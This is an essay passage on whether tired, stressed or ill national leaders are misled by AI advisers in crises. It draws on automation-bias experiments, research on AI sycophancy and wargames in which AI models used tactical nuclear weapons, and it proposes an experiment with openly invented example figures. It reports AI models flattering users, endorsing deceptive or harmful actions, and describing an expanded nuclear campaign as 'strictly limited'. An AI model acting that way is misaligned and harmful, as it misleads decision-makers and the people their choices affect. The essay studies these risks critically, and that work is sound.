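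A president who asks an AI model for advice has to check the answer against intelligence reports or other people's views, which takes patience and working memory. He may check only that the answer makes sense if he is tired, or only the parts he dislikes if he is overconfident. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, suggests that AI models' assured language may convey more confidence than their answers deserve, though it found no study that tested this directly.

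Colleagues may also miss signs of impairment if a leader consults an AI model instead of them. They noticed Roosevelt's daze in 1945 and Nixon's apparent drunkenness in 1973 by talking to the two men. If a president typed the same question to an AI model three times, the model might answer politely each time, and his colleagues might not know he had repeated himself. If staff could read a log of his questions, they could compare it with his questions on a normal day, which would give them strong evidence of a change in him. But a leader who fears looking unfit has a good reason to keep the log private.

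### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, could tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of the timed rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was well tested, and whether the recommendation was right.

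People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% among those with the most. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. A leader who has used AI a little may therefore rely on it more than one who has never tried it.

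Switching was sometimes the right choice, because some of the advice was right. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated good switches from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the trials analyzed, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

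Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice while the public scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task probably doesn't fully explain it.

Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice can also be disastrous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output while under extreme stress.

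Medical experts have done much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

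The difference may be partly because people in the aircraft experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the radiologists seem to have seen the suggestion along with the image. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports an experiment in which trainee teachers who first judged a case themselves were harder to mislead. A leader could likewise write down a view before consulting the model.

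People who decide before seeing an AI's advice may stick to a wrong answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a system that gave advice only when it disagreed with the user. Users kept their own correct answer 84% of the time when the advice was wrong, but they also kept their own wrong answer 41% of the time when the advice was right. Overall, they did not perform significantly better or worse than people who received advice in other ways.

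### Deadlines, stress and lost sleep

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that it does "robust", and tests a new measure of reliance on the assumption that programmers would rely more on machines with one hour to finish a task than with four. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed, and cites an experiment in which people relied less on automation when time was short.

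Their own experiment supports a moderate effect. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they did it again with an AI model's estimates in front of them. Half the images in each round had a 10-second limit. A standard measure of influence is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a president thinks there is a 20% chance that an attack was deliberate, reads an AI estimate of 70% and settles on 45%, the weight given to the AI's estimate is 25 / 50, or 0.5. In a related statistical model of the pathologists' answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one.

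The AI advice made the experts more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But accepting the advice also changed 38 judgments about whether a sample passed an important threshold from right to wrong, and only 29 from wrong to right. Half of the 38 were made under a time limit. The errors in those 19 cases were larger than in the other 19, at 27.8 points against 19.4, but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

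High stakes may not make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research showing that people take less AI advice when it is hard to process. A president with a headache might ignore a long, careful answer and accept a short one that sounds confident.

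Doroc, Yadav and Murawski found that students whose cortisol rose under stress made poorer decisions on problems with objectively correct answers, so stressed people may have more reason to accept help. But when other researchers stressed volunteers by reminding them of the Covid-19 pandemic, the stress did not significantly change the decisions they made with an AI adviser.

Sleep loss can make people check a machine's advice more carefully. In one experiment, 32 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an automated aid, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. Near the end of each student's second session, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students whose second session was during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 whose second session was at night. The sleepy students had been checking the aid's diagnoses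 more thoroughly, perhaps because they knew they were likely to make mistakes.

The students' extra care is the best reason to doubt that exhaustion makes leaders gullible. But the students could confirm a diagnosis by opening a few gauges, and a leader can't check another government's intentions that way. The extra care also took effort, and the students grew slower at a secondary task, which matters because a president in a crisis has many other tasks.

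A short pause before acting on AI advice may help a tired or ill leader. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users had to wait ten seconds before deciding whenever their trust in the AI was very high. The wait reduced misplaced reliance on the AI and improved accuracy. Even a president with ten minutes to answer a missile warning would have time for such a pause.

### An adviser that agrees

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with their users or flatter them. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users.

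Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments on personal disputes, people who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. Personal disputes are very different from military crises, and developers have since tried to reduce the flattery. But if leaders react the same way, they will tend to prefer the adviser that challenges them least.

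An adviser's agreement is useful only if it is more likely when the leader is right. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a president's plans are good, and that a frank colleague agrees with 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. The colleague is four times as likely to agree with a good plan as with a bad one, so the colleague's agreement raises the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 80%. A sycophantic model that agrees with 90% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones is only 1.125 times as likely to agree with a good plan, so its agreement raises the chance from 50% to about 53%. A president who gives the model's agreement as much weight as the colleague's will be far too confident in the plans it agrees with.

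A sycophantic model would do the most harm to a leader who had replaced frank colleagues with it. In October 1973 Admiral Moorer, who had military experience that Kissinger lacked, told him that one of his ideas was dangerous. In November 1956 Eden's ministers, who could withhold their support, refused to let the fighting continue. A model might supply military expertise like Moorer's, but the leader can ignore it, reword the question or start a new conversation.

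### AI models in simulated crises

Agreeable models can still recommend extreme actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some scenarios had a deadline.

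| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are smaller ones meant for use against military forces. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made its already extreme choices worse. In Payne's main results, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of games. People often misquote that figure as the rate of nuclear use.

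In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign and described it as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". An exhausted leader skimming such advice might notice the word "limited" and miss how extreme the proposal was.

The models in Payne's study played leaders and did not advise human ones. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the other details. The models' developers have since released newer ones, which may behave differently.

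The wording of the scenario may matter as much as the model. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models set their own goals and avoided war, both at first and after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The designers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

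League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives may cause escalation, whereas other analysts blame the large amount of writing about threats and deterrence in the models' training data. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their models wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu, which could account for some of the difference in results.

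If the stated objective does drive escalation, a president who starts by asking an AI how to win a dispute may get a more dangerous answer than one who starts by asking how to end it. A leader whose attention has narrowed from fatigue or illness can easily confuse the two goals.

### What a tireless adviser could add

An AI adviser could help most with tasks that tired people do badly. It could list options that nobody has discussed, including doing nothing for a day. For a president as ill as Roosevelt was in 1944, it could summarize papers he would otherwise leave unread. It could also collect objections from across the government. Eden heard little from his ambassadors before Suez, and a one-page summary of their doubts would have taken him a few minutes to read.

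AI may be most useful for tracking assumptions. Staff could record on the first day of a crisis that a plan to retaliate for an attack assumes China ordered it, and have the model check that assumption against every new report. If the evidence changed on the sixth day, the model could immediately alert several other officials and the president, who would be more likely to need the reminder when tired.

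Some evidence supports such benefits. AI advice reduced the pathologists' errors under time pressure, and the sleepy engineering students diagnosed faults as quickly as they did by day when they had the more automated of two aids. But those students struggled more when they had to work without it again. A government that lost its network in a cyberattack could face the same problem.

The adviser could also miss things. If officials get used to its alerts, they may assume nothing has changed when it sends none. In two of Payne's games, Gemini noted signs of danger from GPT-5.2 but still predicted too mild a move. A model also cannot summarize dissent that a leader has kept out of its files, and Eden would probably have kept the secret agreement at Sèvres out of them. A longer list of options can also make an extreme one look moderate, as Post, Slovic and McDermott found.

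### Would leaders listen?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that much of the worry about leaders deferring to AI on nuclear decisions is misplaced. In its view, political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to hand their most important decision to a machine or blindly follow its advice, voters would punish anyone who proposed handing it over, and authoritarian rulers dislike sharing power. A US law passed for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

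This is a good reason to doubt that leaders will hand over the decision, but advice can influence a leader who would never obey it. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, even though they had the final say. AI Frontiers also warns that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear in a crisis, and an AI model that answers within seconds could easily supply those ideas.

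Self-confidence is also poor protection against sycophancy, because even a leader confident enough to reject advice that contradicts him has no reason to reject a model's advice when it supports his view.

### An experiment to decide between these views

Researchers could test whether AI helps or harms tired decision-makers by recruiting former officials and senior officers, who are closer to leaders in age and experience than students are. Each would work through a set of short crisis scenarios when rested and a similar set after 24 hours awake, two weeks apart and in random order. They would have an AI adviser for only some of the scenarios. A key fact would change halfway through each scenario to test whether they revised their plans.

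Some of the advice would be wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) offers a precedent for emergency medicine. It gave 35 clinicians 12 cases, some without AI, some with AI information and some with AI recommendations as well, and the simulated system was right 75% of the time. The crisis scenarios would need outcomes that outside experts could score without knowing who had slept. The results might look like these invented success rates:

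| | No AI | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 85% | 70% |
| Sleep-deprived | 60% | 80% | 30% |

They would show how often an adviser can be wrong before it does more harm than good:

break-even error rate = gain from right advice / (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

Correct advice raised sleep-deprived people's success rate by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30, so advice would help them on average if it were wrong less than 40% of the time (20 / 50). For rested people, the gain was 5 points and the loss was 10, so the threshold is about 33% (5 / 15). Although wrong advice hurt sleep-deprived people more, an adviser that was wrong a quarter of the time would help them more on average, raising their success rate from 60% to 67.5% and the rested group's only from 80% to about 81%.

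Better decisions on average would not be enough to recommend such an adviser, because one mistaken missile strike could outweigh many small improvements. The researchers would have to report separately how severe the errors were. If tired officials checked the advice as carefully as the engineering students did, wrong advice would harm their decisions much less than the table assumes, and the case for giving them an AI adviser would be stronger.

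The experiment would be feasible. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 30%, researchers would need about 84 independent decisions by sleep-deprived people, 42 made without advice and 42 with wrong advice. They could then repeat it with a rested colleague reading the exchange, to measure how often the colleague catches bad advice that the tired person accepts.
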